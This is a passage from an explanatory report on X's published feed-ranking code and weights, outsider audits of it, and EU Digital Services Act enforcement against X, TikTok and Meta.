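The results conflict less than they appear to. Switching between ranked and chronological feeds had no detectable effect on hostility between parties on Facebook or X, but the switch changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed brought more untrustworthy content and less incivility, which could push people's feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of hostile content and little else, and they did find an effect.

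The opinions that shifted on X were about current events, and people change their minds about a war or a criminal investigation more easily than about which party they support. About half of the posts in X's ranked feed were also political, compared with only a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook. X's ranking favoured one side, possibly because of its owner's preferences, so another platform's ranking might move opinions in a different direction or not at all.

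None of these experiments measures how a ranking affects a whole society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials work well for outcomes that concern separate individuals but poorly for outcomes such as a country's polarisation, where people influence each other. The users whom Guess and colleagues moved to a chronological feed still lived among people who used the ranked one.

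## X: what the published ranking code lets outsiders check

Outsiders still don't know exactly which ranking Meta's 2020 experiments tested. X has been more open. It has published code for its "For You" feed several times since March 2023 and added the weights in August 2026, so anyone can now read which user actions the feed is set to reward. But X has not released the full trained model that predicts those actions, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

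### What X published and when

The ranking code that Twitter first released in March 2023 did not let outsiders determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", although Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that any interested person would be able to. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an article from a research centre at New York University, pointed out that key parameters and the model's input features were missing. X also supplied no build file for the whole system, according to *the algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code. Without these, outsiders could read the code but could not easily assemble and run it.

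In September 2025 X added about 65,000 lines to this code in one update, including connections to its language model, Grok. In January 2026 it published a separate, rewritten system whose ranking model is called Phoenix. Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next major release came 16 weeks later, and the one after that took another 13 weeks.

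The January code included the scoring formula but not the values of its weights. For example, it multiplied the predicted chance of a reply by a constant called REPLY_WEIGHT, but X had left out the file that set the constant, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. The code for rescaling the scores was also missing, according to skills.sh's *x algo scoring*. Readers could tell that replies raised a post's score and reports lowered it, but not how many likes a reply was worth.

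In May X added the small trained version of Phoenix mentioned earlier and Grox, software that sorts posts by subject and looks for spam and rule-breaking. It published the weights on 13 August, together with the code that filters posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, judged this release far more informative than the earlier ones.

| Release | Weights | Trained ranking model | Detection of spam and rule-breaking |
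|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published separately | None | Some training code, no trained classifiers |
| September 2025 | 30, all set to zero | None | Names of Grok's labels, but no prompts or model |
| January 2026 | Names without values | None | Not yet included |
| May 2026 | Names without values | Small demonstration version | Code for several classifiers |
| August 2026 | Values included | Full version withheld | Filtering code, without the Grok systems that predict violations |

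Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the Grok systems because it fears spammers would use them to get around its rules. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists other gaps, including Grox's prompts (the written instructions for its language model) and the auction that selects advertisements. X also replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99. The published parts don't include the user records on which X trains its models either.

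The August release came with a settings page called "Under the Hood", where users can download the labels X has put on their account and posts over the past month. Labels can limit how many people see a post, so the page lets users check whether X may have restricted them. X is testing the page on a random sample of accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times in the previous month.

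A user who finds a label in their file can't check how Grok arrived at it. One person's file also can't show whether X labels supporters of one party more often than supporters of another. Researchers could test that by collecting files from many volunteers, but they would also have to judge whether each label was deserved.

### What the feed is set to reward

The table gives the main weights from the August release.

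| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These figures come from people who read the code. Social Media Today relays rounded versions from Truman Dickerson, a Business Insider reporter. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a post by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, gives the decimals. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, has the same figures for likes, replies, copied links and reports. X updates the file from time to time, so any number someone relies on is worth checking there.

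The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online tool, still uses older weights, including 0.5, 13.5 and 75. These match the 2023 weights for a like, a reply, and a reply that the post's author engages with. A reply was worth 27 likes in 2023 but is worth ten now. CSMaP miscopied the weights, putting a reply at 27 retweets and a retweet at two likes, which would make a reply worth 54 likes.

The weights in X's ranking code multiply the model's predictions for one viewer, not the likes and reports a post has already received. Many people misread them and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report (234) is 468 times the weight for a like (0.5). X's code now contains a long comment correcting this mistake, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The weights also allow for how common each action is. Reports are so rare that their tiny predicted probability would barely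 affect the score without a large weight.

Suppose the model predicts that a particular viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A, which is provocative, a 6% chance of replying to it and a 0.02% chance of reporting it. For post B, which is pleasant, it predicts a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report from the same viewer.

A: (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.06 × 5) − (0.0002 × 234) = 0.303

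B: (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 5) = 0.15

Post A scores twice as high as Post B, although the viewer is only half as likely to like it. The two posts would tie if the chance of the viewer reporting Post A rose from one in 5,000 to about one in 1,170. A 0.4% chance of the viewer tapping "not interested" on Post A, a milder rejection, would lower its score to 0.13 and put Post B first. A provocative post therefore ranks well as long as people argue with it and seldom reject it.

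Because the formula uses predictions, a thousand coordinated reports do not subtract 234,000 points from a post. They could still harm the post indirectly, by changing what the model learns or by triggering X's safety systems.

X then adjusts the score. It multiplies posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. It also marks down repeated posts by one author, multiplying each post's score by

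0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of posts by the same author that rank above it. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. X can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth place.

Another adjustment is the bonus for friends' posts, which Bier credited with reducing ragebait. When the viewer and the author follow each other, the bonus adds 15 to an original post's reply weight, raising it from 5 to 20. Suppose Post A comes from a stranger and Post B from a friend. The discount for strangers lowers Post A's score to 0.227, which is still above Post B's old score of 0.15. The bonus raises Post B's score to 0.30 and puts it first.

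The published code also lets outsiders check Bier's description. In the post that 404 Media quoted, he put the increase at 15 times, but going from 5 to 20 is a fourfold increase. He may have described an addition of 15 as a multiple, or X may have changed the setting between July and August. Outsiders cannot tell from the code whether ragebait fell.

### Following a post back through the code

Outsiders can rely on conclusions drawn from these weights only if the published code is complete, X runs that code, and the trained model behaves as X describes. They would still have to judge separately whether the resulting feed is acceptable.

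Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* examines completeness in the most detail. It covers the older system after its September 2025 update, not the rewritten one, so its findings do not account for the weights published in August. The older code has about 615,000 lines. Audits that read source code are rare. A review of 176 algorithm audits found only one, which dealt with news apps.

Bekavac and Mayer first listed the features that X had described as live or recently changed, such as Grok and paid verification. For each feature, they traced the code back from the finished timeline to whatever produced it. They set aside code that the released feed never calls. Wherever working code depended on something X had not released, they recorded a dead end. They used Anthropic's Claude models to trace references between files, then checked every claim about the code themselves. They graded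 each component by how much an outsider can learn about it.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its numbers | The feed drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II | The rule, but not the numbers X uses | The discount for strangers' posts |
| III | That the code calls an outside service, and what comes back | Grok's labels for a post |
| IV | Only a name | The table that lists "evergreen" content |

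To show how these classes combine, they traced how the code scores a paying subscriber's reply for someone who does not follow that subscriber. Outsiders can see the age limit in full. A model called Navi, which X has not released, then predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The code multiplies these predictions by weights that are all zero in the published version. Every post would then score zero, so X must set the real weights elsewhere.

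The code next multiplies the score by 0.75 because the author is a stranger and by another 0.75 because the post is a reply. That leaves 56% of the score, unless X has overridden either factor. If X has switched Grok's filters on, they remove posts that Grok has labelled as spam, gore, adult or violent, but the release doesn't show how Grok assigns those labels.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in the release, including both ranking models, the weights, the definitions of Grok's labels and the switches that determine which parts run. An auditor with only this release can't tell which kinds of engagement the feed rewards or how often Grok's filters remove legitimate posts.

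They also found 36 references to missing settings that looked like dead ends but belonged to abandoned code. These included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranker. An auditor who overlooked this could accuse X of using mechanisms that its released feed code no longer calls.

The published code does not show how much paid verification affects a post's reach. The March 2023 version multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The effect on reach was uncertain because doubling a score does not double a post's audience, as Narayanan explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The September 2025 code no longer applies these boosts, but its ranking model still receives the author's checkmark as an input. The model may have learned to raise subscribers' scores,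 lower them or ignore the checkmark. An auditor with access to the model could test this by scoring pairs of posts that differ only in the checkmark.

Grok can also assign a post a political label, such as left, right or neutral. X's engineers state in a comment that this label is used only for metrics and does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts them. But the code has an option, off by default, to record how many left-wing and right-wing posts it serves each user. The code does not show whether X has turned this option on, or whether it uses the counts for advertising or to train other models.

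The release also contains extra channels for evergreen posts and videos, but not the criteria X uses to select them. These channels are off by default too. If X uses them, some posts have a route into people's feeds that other posts lack.

The August release partly fills the gap for the new system by supplying the weights Bekavac and Mayer had asked for. They also wanted Grok's prompts, accuracy figures for each of its labels, and a list of which code is in use. The prompts alone would not make Grok's decisions reproducible, because a language model can label the same post differently when run again. Auditors would also need the labels X stored at the time.

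### Does X run the code it publishes?

Bekavac and Mayer can describe the released code but not what X's servers do. Even if X published every line, it could change a setting on its servers without updating the public file. Musk said in March 2023 that Twitter would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. At that pace, X would have made 45 to 90 updates between its releases of May and August 2026. The older public code has had only two substantive updates since its first release.

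On 15 July 2026 Musk promised that X would publish all of its code after a security review and invite third parties to verify that the live system matched the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

The release four weeks later delivered part of this. Outside researchers with early access to the code managed to train and run Phoenix's scoring system independently, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Their test shows that the scoring code works outside the company, but it cannot show that X's servers use the same code with the same weights and filters. Reviewers would need access to the live system to compare it with the published code, and they would have to repeat the comparison after each change. Neither ETV Bharat nor Kumari mentions such a comparison. The release also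 fell short of "without exception", since X kept the Grok systems private.

Users can catch some differences between the published code and the running system by looking at their own feeds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the August code puts suggested accounts in sixth place and any survey in twelfth. If many people saw the suggestions in ninth place, X would be running different code, or at least testing different settings on those users. Seeing them in sixth place would not prove that the running system gives a reply a weight of 5.

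The weights are hard to infer from a feed. A post can rank high because X gives replies a large weight or because the model expects this viewer to reply, and users see neither the weight nor the prediction. X also reorders posts after ranking them so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones. Without an inspection of X's servers or cryptographic proof, outsiders have to rely on what the company says about the weights.

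### Testing the model that makes the predictions

In an interview carried by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, described the ranker and the scoring system as something "you can even run yourself outside the company", which is an advance on 2023.

Some of X's claims are easy to test with a runnable version of the code. For example, X states that a post's score does not depend on which other posts the model scores at the same time. An auditor can check this by scoring the same post alongside two different sets of posts and comparing the results.

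But the small model that X released in May has only two layers, and the full model may make different predictions. Suppose the small model gives a calm post and an angry post the same 2% chance of a reply because it has not learned to tell them apart. The full model might predict 1% for the calm post and 6% for the angry one. With the same published weights, only the full model would favour the angry post. Researchers who train Phoenix on their own data have the same problem, because a model's predictions depend on the behaviour in its training data.

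X has left much of the ranking to its model. In May it announced that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the information that engineers previously selected and calculated for the model. X's staff still choose the weights, the bonus for friends and the discount for strangers, so the published code is fairly good evidence of their decisions, provided X runs it, but poor evidence of what the model learned.

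An auditor would check the predictions by comparing them with what users did. If the model predicts a 1% chance of a reply each time a post is shown, 10,000 showings should produce about 100 replies. The auditor could repeat the comparison for left-wing and right-wing posts, or for subscribers and other users. A model that overestimated how often users would report one side's posts would rank those posts lower, even though the weights are the same for everyone. The auditor would need X's records of predictions and responses.

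### From weights to outcomes

Even complete and verified code would not show whether the feed is good for the people who use it. In the example above, Post A ranks above Post B because the viewer is more likely to reply to it. Post A gets the same score whether the viewer enjoys the argument or regrets seeing the post.

The weights help explain findings from other studies. The 2023 audit of Twitter found that the ranking selected angrier tweets, and a later study found that people often reply to posts that clash with their values. A large weight on replies could produce both results. If X cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, Post B would rank first, scoring 0.11 to 0.06. X could make that change for a random group of users and ask them, as in the 2023 audit, whether they wanted the posts they saw.

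Bekavac and Mayer recommend combining the two kinds of evidence in this way. They cite Twitter's own finding that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries, and a test-account audit that found a right-leaning bias in new accounts' feeds during the 2024 US election. The code can help outsiders find the cause of such a bias, which might be the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights, paid verification or a special channel. The cause also matters legally, because platforms' protection from liability for users' posts does not cover their own design decisions.

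The August code can also withhold a fixed percentage of posts, which could help X measure effects by comparing people who saw a post with people who did not. The selection is made separately for each pair of post and viewer, and the same pair always gets the same result. The percentage is zero by default. Raising it would not create a control group for the ranking, because everyone's feed would still be ranked in the same way.

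A weight also doesn't set a limit that an auditor could enforce. The −234 for reports shows how strongly X wants to avoid posts a viewer would report, but not how many of them it is willing to show. The number of unwanted posts shown could double with every published weight unchanged, because it also depends on what people post and what the model predicts.

### Do published weights help people game the feed?

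Marketers began to use the weights within days. Foreground Digital told its readers to "Make posts people forward", and Social Media Today gave brands similar advice. Some of this advice may improve posts, since a post worth sending to a friend is often a better one. But a creator can also beg followers to copy the link, or join a group whose members copy each other's links.

The large weight on copying links makes begging tempting. The weight is large partly because people seldom copy links. Suppose begging raised a viewer's predicted chance of copying a link from 0.1% to 1%. That part of the score would rise from 0.02 to 0.20, more than Post B's entire score, even though the post had not improved. If enough creators did this, copied links would become a poor indicator of quality, as Goodhart's law predicts, and X would have to lower the weight.

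Secrecy would not prevent such gaming. Facebook did not publish its weights in 2018, yet Polish political parties worked out within about a year that negative posts did better. Organisations that post constantly can learn what a feed rewards by watching their own results, so secrecy mainly disadvantages researchers and people who post less. In the clickbait model discussed earlier, publishing the measure could improve quality but did not always make viewers better off.

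The objection is much stronger for spam and abuse detection. A spammer with a copy of the classifier and its cutoff could rewrite a message until it passed, trying thousands of versions without posting any of them. An author who learns that replies have a weight of 5, by contrast, still has to get people to reply. Bekavac and Mayer accept that fully disclosing moderation rules would help coordinated groups evade them, but point out that outsiders cannot judge whether X's reasons justify a particular omission.

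X could publish its weights and show the prompts and cutoffs only to auditors bound to confidentiality. The auditors could then test whether the filters treat political groups alike without revealing the prompts and cutoffs to spammers. Bekavac and Mayer think researchers might obtain such material under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives approved researchers access to some unpublished data but does not mention source code.

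## European audit and data-access rules, and the decision against X

X chooses which parts of its code to publish, but in the European Union the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to explain how they rank content, assess the harm their ranking might do, pay for a yearly audit and give data to regulators and researchers. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law, for a misleading badge, a faulty advertising archive and barriers to researchers. It has not yet decided whether X's ranking complies with the law.

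### What the law asks of a feed

Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They have to name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but the article doesn't mention numbers. A company could probably comply by writing that its feed ranks posts partly by how likely a user is to reply, without disclosing whether a reply counts for 10 likes or 27.

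Other duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 38, these platforms must offer a version of each feed that does not use profiling, which is automated analysis of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests. A chronological feed can satisfy this requirement and also gives researchers a baseline for comparisons like the 2023 audit of Twitter. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom won this option in court for Instagram users in the Netherlands, according to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026).

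Article 34 requires the same platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children and people's well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute to each risk. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective countermeasures, which can include testing and changing the recommender.

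These two articles come closest to addressing the problem of proxies, because they list goals, set on the public's behalf, that a company must not sacrifice for engagement. But they let the company choose how to measure harm to well-being and how much to tolerate, so its measure may be as poor a proxy for harm as clicks were for satisfaction.

A company can also leave a risk out of its reports altogether. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned the chatbot Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok undress people in photographs, and it generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. One of X's reports had classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related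 system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this.

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, publishes a yearly overview of these risks with the Commission. The first came out in November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, and listed illegal content and effects on fundamental rights among the recurring problems. Such an overview covers many platforms, so it can't show whether one feed has become worse.

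### Auditors chosen by the company

Article 37 requires each of the largest platforms to pay for an outside audit every year. In the first round, published in late 2024, KPMG audited TikTok, EY audited Meta and Google, and FTI Consulting audited X. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. But the company picks the auditor, and a firm that gives many negative opinions may worry about losing next year's contract.

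For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion. The standard of proof is "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. It has no fixed error rate, unlike the statistical tests that researchers use on feeds. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to set out how it will make them or explain why it won't.

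A positive opinion means more for some articles than for others. To check compliance with Article 38, an auditor can look for a feed without profiling and test whether it ignores the user's past behaviour. Compliance with Articles 34 and 35 is harder to check. Suppose a video platform has identified a risk that its feed shows teenagers too many sad videos, made a team responsible for the problem and installed software that spaces such videos out. An auditor can confirm all of this from documents, interviews and the software's settings without learning whether sad videos make up 5% or 50% of a teenager's feed.

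EU audit rules allow auditors to run measurements and experiments on a platform's algorithms. Auditors have a reason to do so because Article 35 requires countermeasures to be effective, but the DSA doesn't set the threshold they would need to judge effectiveness. A positive opinion on these two articles is therefore mainly evidence about the company's procedures, unless the auditor also reports what the feed showed. Solarova and colleagues propose using test accounts in checks on DSA compliance, which would provide evidence of outcomes that doesn't come from the company.

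An audit also doesn't settle whether a company has obeyed the law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) records that X cited the conclusions of its independent audit in defence of its advertising archive, but the Commission found the archive in breach.

### Public data and internal data

Article 40 gives researchers two separate rights to data, which differ in what they cover and in who decides on an application.

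| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Posts, like counts and other things visible on the platform | Unpublished records, such as what the feed recommended to users |
| Who can apply | Researchers studying systemic risks, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers at research organisations |
| Who decides | The platform, at first | A national regulator |

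Public data can show which posts spread but rarely why. Internal data are much more useful for checking whether a proxy has failed, because they can include the results of the company's own experiments. A researcher might request results like those leaked from Facebook's experiments on reshares.

The European Commission published the detailed rules for access to internal data in a "delegated act" on 2 July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The rules took effect that October. Researchers need approval from a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. They have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and explain why their project needs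 it.

If the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base approves the project, it sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides. Meta, Google, TikTok and X all have their EU bases in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator makes most of the decisions that matter for research on feeds.

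Under this procedure, the company no longer makes the final decision, as Meta did in its 2020 election project. But researchers still have to describe the data they want. The delegated act requires companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, which helps only if it is specific enough to reveal that a relevant experiment exists. So far, the main outside evidence on X's and TikTok's feeds has come from test accounts, browser extensions and donated records rather than vetted access.

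Regulators have broader powers than researchers. Article 40 lets them demand data and an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. The Commission can also inspect a company's offices and order access to its databases and algorithms, so it could check whether X's servers use the published weights.

### A badge, an archive and a form for researchers

The DSA's main duties began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. X's first risk assessment was due that day, but X submitted it on 14 September. In October the Commission asked about X's compliance with ten articles, including Articles 27, 34, 35 and 38. It opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023. The decision of 5 December 2025 covers none of those four articles. The Commission addressed it to three companies in the group and to Musk personally.

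The first breach concerns the blue checkmark. Twitter had given it to accounts whose owners' identities it had confirmed, but X sold it to subscribers without changing how it looked. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to find out what the checkmark meant. The Commission judged this deceptive under Article 25.

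X also ranks subscribers' replies higher under a post, with a bigger boost for higher-paying tiers. This is the closest the decision comes to addressing ranking. The Commission treated the boost as one reason the badge was misleading, and it did not have to establish how paid replies affect the quality of conversation.

The second breach concerns the archive of advertisements that Article 39 requires. Users had to choose one EU country, one advertiser and a period for each search, so they couldn't look for campaigns by advertisers they didn't already know about. Each search took three minutes and 20 seconds, even when it found nothing, because X's tool checked for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. The Commission concluded that X had lengthened the wait artificially.

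Outsiders supplied some of the best evidence on the archive. The Institut des Systèmes Complexes, a French research institute, compared it with advertisements that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024. Only 58% of those advertisements were in the archive, and the Commission's research supported the finding. X's records left out advertisements from suspended or deleted accounts, which are presumably the ones investigators most want. Researchers could test a platform's internal data in the same way, by comparing its record of recommendations with what volunteers saw.

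The third breach concerns access to public data under Article 40(12). For the first few months, X had no procedure for researchers apart from an email address it did not publicise. Researchers could also pay up to $5,000 for commercial access or use a free service limited to 1,500 posts a month. At that rate, it would have taken nearly a year to collect just the ten-post chronological timelines in the 2023 Twitter audit, which contained about 17,300 posts.

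X later introduced an application form but approved nobody before 26 January 2024, and by May it had rejected 95.8% of applications. It rejected some researchers solely because they worked outside the EU, although they were studying risks within it. Successful applicants got a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly volume under Twitter's old academic programme. X also banned scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, although the Commission considers scraping necessary for research on X's recommender.

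The Commission called these infringements "self-explanatory". Anyone could time a search or count rejected applications. Fabbri suggests that harder questions, such as whether a feed is addictive, may require other tools.

### How the decision became public

The Commission announced the fine in a press release but did not publish the decision. Alaphilippe's organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked for the text in early January 2026. *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision by subpoena and published it first. The committee published it on 28 January, according to MLex's *Reasons for EU's €120m fine on X published by US House Judiciary* (2026).

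Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee called the decision's reasoning "weak and a pretext for censorship". Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s €120 Million X Decision* disputes that assessment. None of the three breaches concerns a failure to remove posts. For nearly four months, readers who wanted to check the reasoning had to use a copy released by opponents of the fine. The Commission told EU DisinfoLab that publishing the decision might make companies less willing to cooperate with its investigations. It had published the decision by 22 May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

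In June 2024 the Commission also refused to release X's first risk assessment, citing its open investigation, X's commercial interests and a general presumption against disclosure (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine whether it could release the report, but it did not do so, and her recommendations aren't binding. She closed the case in February 2026 and rejected the idea that a general presumption of secrecy could cover such reports. The DSA requires companies to publish their risk and audit reports, but only after the audit, and they may remove confidential passages.

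### The action plan of July 2026

The decision gave X 90 working days to propose how it would repair the archive and open up its public data, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's plan on 15 July 2026. *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists faster screening of applications, free access to public data and new terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping it. X will also add better search features and an API to the archive.

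X has also promised "appropriate data volumes", according to Pala (2026) in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*. Neither Pala nor the Commission's announcement gives a number, so outsiders can't tell whether the new allowance will exceed the old one of a million posts a month. At that rate, collecting as many posts as the Northwestern University experiment analysed would take 20 months.

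The permission to scrape may matter more for research on ranking, because a list of posts does not show which ones the feed recommended. But the permission covers only public data. Each account sees a different "For You" page, and X might argue that the page isn't public even if every post on it is. The Commission's view that research on X's recommender requires scraping would count against that argument.

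An independent external auditor will check whether X has made the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations in full. The audit covers the archive and researchers' access to data but not the ranking. On 15 June, the European Board for Digital Services objected that X's proposed audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must consider, and it accepted the plan.

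X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and then another six months to submit the audit. The Commission may therefore have to wait until July 2027, almost four years after the duty took effect, for an auditor's confirmation that researchers can get public data from X.

X's owners are also trying to overturn the decision. EUR-Lex's *Case T-120/26* (2026) records that X.AI Holdings has asked the EU's General Court to annul it, or at least the part addressed to that company. In September the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had a solid case and would defend it in court, according to ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026). If X's owners win, the action plan will probably lose its legal basis, though Article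 40(12) will still apply.

### The open inquiry into X's ranking

The part of the 2023 proceedings that concerns the recommender is still open. In January 2025 the Commission took three further steps to investigate it, as EUbusiness reported in *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act*. One was an order for X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommender until the end of 2025. Such an order is useful when a recommender drifts, because investigators who arrive late can still reconstruct the earlier feed.

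On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended this inquiry and opened a separate one into Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In the extended inquiry, the Commission is examining whether X has properly assessed and reduced all systemic risks from its recommender, including those of its switch to a "Grok-based" system (Law Society Gazette, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*). The Commission said it could conduct interviews and inspections, and impose interim measures if X made no meaningful changes to its service.

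The Commission's inquiry may not reveal how far Grok's biases affect Phoenix, X's new ranking model, although The Decoder expects it to in *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The Commission could find X in breach for launching the new system without assessing its risks, without having to measure any bias. X could also have assessed the risks carefully and still run a feed that promotes anger.

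The Commission has not announced an outcome on the recommender. The Grok inquiry was also undecided in early December 2026, according to Vergnolle.

### Can the DSA catch a failing proxy?

A regulator with these powers could have discovered the effects of Facebook's 2018 ranking while that ranking was still in use. Facebook's data scientists had surveys and experiments within months of the change, and Article 40 would have let the Commission demand them. The Commission would have needed to know what to ask for, but it could have worked that out from the complaints of publishers and political parties.

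Slow enforcement is a more serious weakness. The Commission took two years to decide on three breaches it considered self-explanatory. The inquiry into X's recommender has lasted longer, so a finding about the 2023 feed would now describe software that X has replaced. Such a finding could still lead to a fine, but it would not show whether the current feed has the same fault.

inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the Commission has reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach across all platforms but has fined only X and the online retailers Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). The article also reports the Commission's reply to critics who call it hesitant, which is that its decisions have to survive in court and that it aims to improve services rather than impose fines for their own sake. A few weak cases could damage the law more than a few slow ones. But a company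 that changes its feed every week can cause and correct a problem long before such a case ends.

Researchers have sometimes got results sooner by going to court themselves. Alaphilippe notes that Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, won a ruling in Germany giving it access to X's data to study possible manipulation around the Hungarian elections. That ruling concerned data for one project, and each further case would take another group time and money.

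Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from the Commission's work. According to Fabbri, the Commission presumes that its evidence, including its requests to companies, should stay confidential. If it closed the inquiry into X's recommender without finding a breach, researchers might never learn whether it had measured what the feed showed people or had only read X's risk reports. The Commission has been willing to judge ranking in another case. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announces a case about the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommendations.

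## European findings on the design of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram

The TikTok "rabbit hole" case is one of three in which the Commission objected in 2026 to how a platform holds people's attention. It announced preliminary findings on TikTok's "addictive design" in February, on Facebook and Instagram in July, and on TikTok's For You feed in November. Each time, it accused the company of failing to properly assess risks to users' wellbeing and to reduce them. These findings are not final decisions.

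### Infinite scroll and "autopilot mode"

The February findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. The European Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that these features constantly "reward" users with new videos and shift the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use. Isola (2026) explains in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that people tend to repeat an action when its rewards are unpredictable, as they do with slot machines, and users don't know whether the next video will be good.

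The Commission says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment. Isola found that TikTok's 2023 risk report listed ten systemic risks, none of them about excessive use. After the Commission opened its investigation in February 2024, TikTok added a category covering online well-being. Its countermeasures included a default screen-time limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. The Commission thinks TikTok's screen-time tools do little because users can easily dismiss them, and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents.

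The European Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, adapt its recommender and disable infinite scroll "over time", which could mean after a certain amount of scrolling or gradually over the coming months. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Stokel-Walker (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

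On 10 July, the European Commission made much the same case against Meta. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta did not consider how features such as autoplay could harm users, and disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. Meta's risk reports do not treat well-being as a separate risk, because the company considers it relevant to every risk. Isola found that the reports never analyse the risks to well-being from features designed for engagement.

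The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". In both cases the Commission relied on the company's risk reports, internal data and documents, answers to its questions, published research and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction.

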